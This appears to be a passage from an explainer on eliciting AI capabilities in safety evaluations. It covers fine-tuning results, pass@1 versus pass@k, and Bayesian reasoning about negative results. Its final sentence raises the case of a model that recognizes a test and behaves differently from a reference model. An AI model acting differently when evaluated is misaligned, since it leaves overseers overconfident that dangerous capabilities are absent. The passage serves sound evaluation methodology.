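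Wallace and colleagues think cybersecurity training helped so little because most of the remaining failures came from general problems, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, and because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on agent tasks. They also say that better data, more elaborate tools or additional pretraining might have improved performance further. The result is good evidence of how much this method adds to this model, but it doesn't show how much other methods could add.

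Fine-tuning a model for an assessment can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Wei and colleagues trained their agent on 33 of its own successful attempts. After five epochs, it did better on new puzzles at every k they tested. After ten, its pass@1 rose on the puzzles used for training, but it did worse at large k. An assessor who kept only the checkpoint with the best pass@1 would have missed some of what the agent could do.

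### How much a failure to find a capability proves

An assessor may sample a model many times, fine-tune it and still not find a capability. This is evidence that the capability is absent only if the procedure would have found it had it been present. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends testing the procedure on a reference model known to have the capability.

Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% belief that a model has some dangerous skill, and the test never gives a false positive. If the test detects the skill in half of the models that have it, a negative result lowers the assessor's belief only to 11%. If it detects the skill in 95% of them, the belief falls to about 1%. Drawing more samples raises the chance of detection, but it also gives an incapable model more chances to pass by luck. If capable and incapable models passed equally often, the result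 would not help the assessor tell them apart, however high the score.

A score of zero can also mean that the task is broken. According to Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents, this is usually the case when a leading model fails a task 100 times out of 100. Assessors can rule this out by checking that a known solution passes the grader. Even then, they would be too confident in the negative result if the model recognized the test and behaved differently from the reference model.
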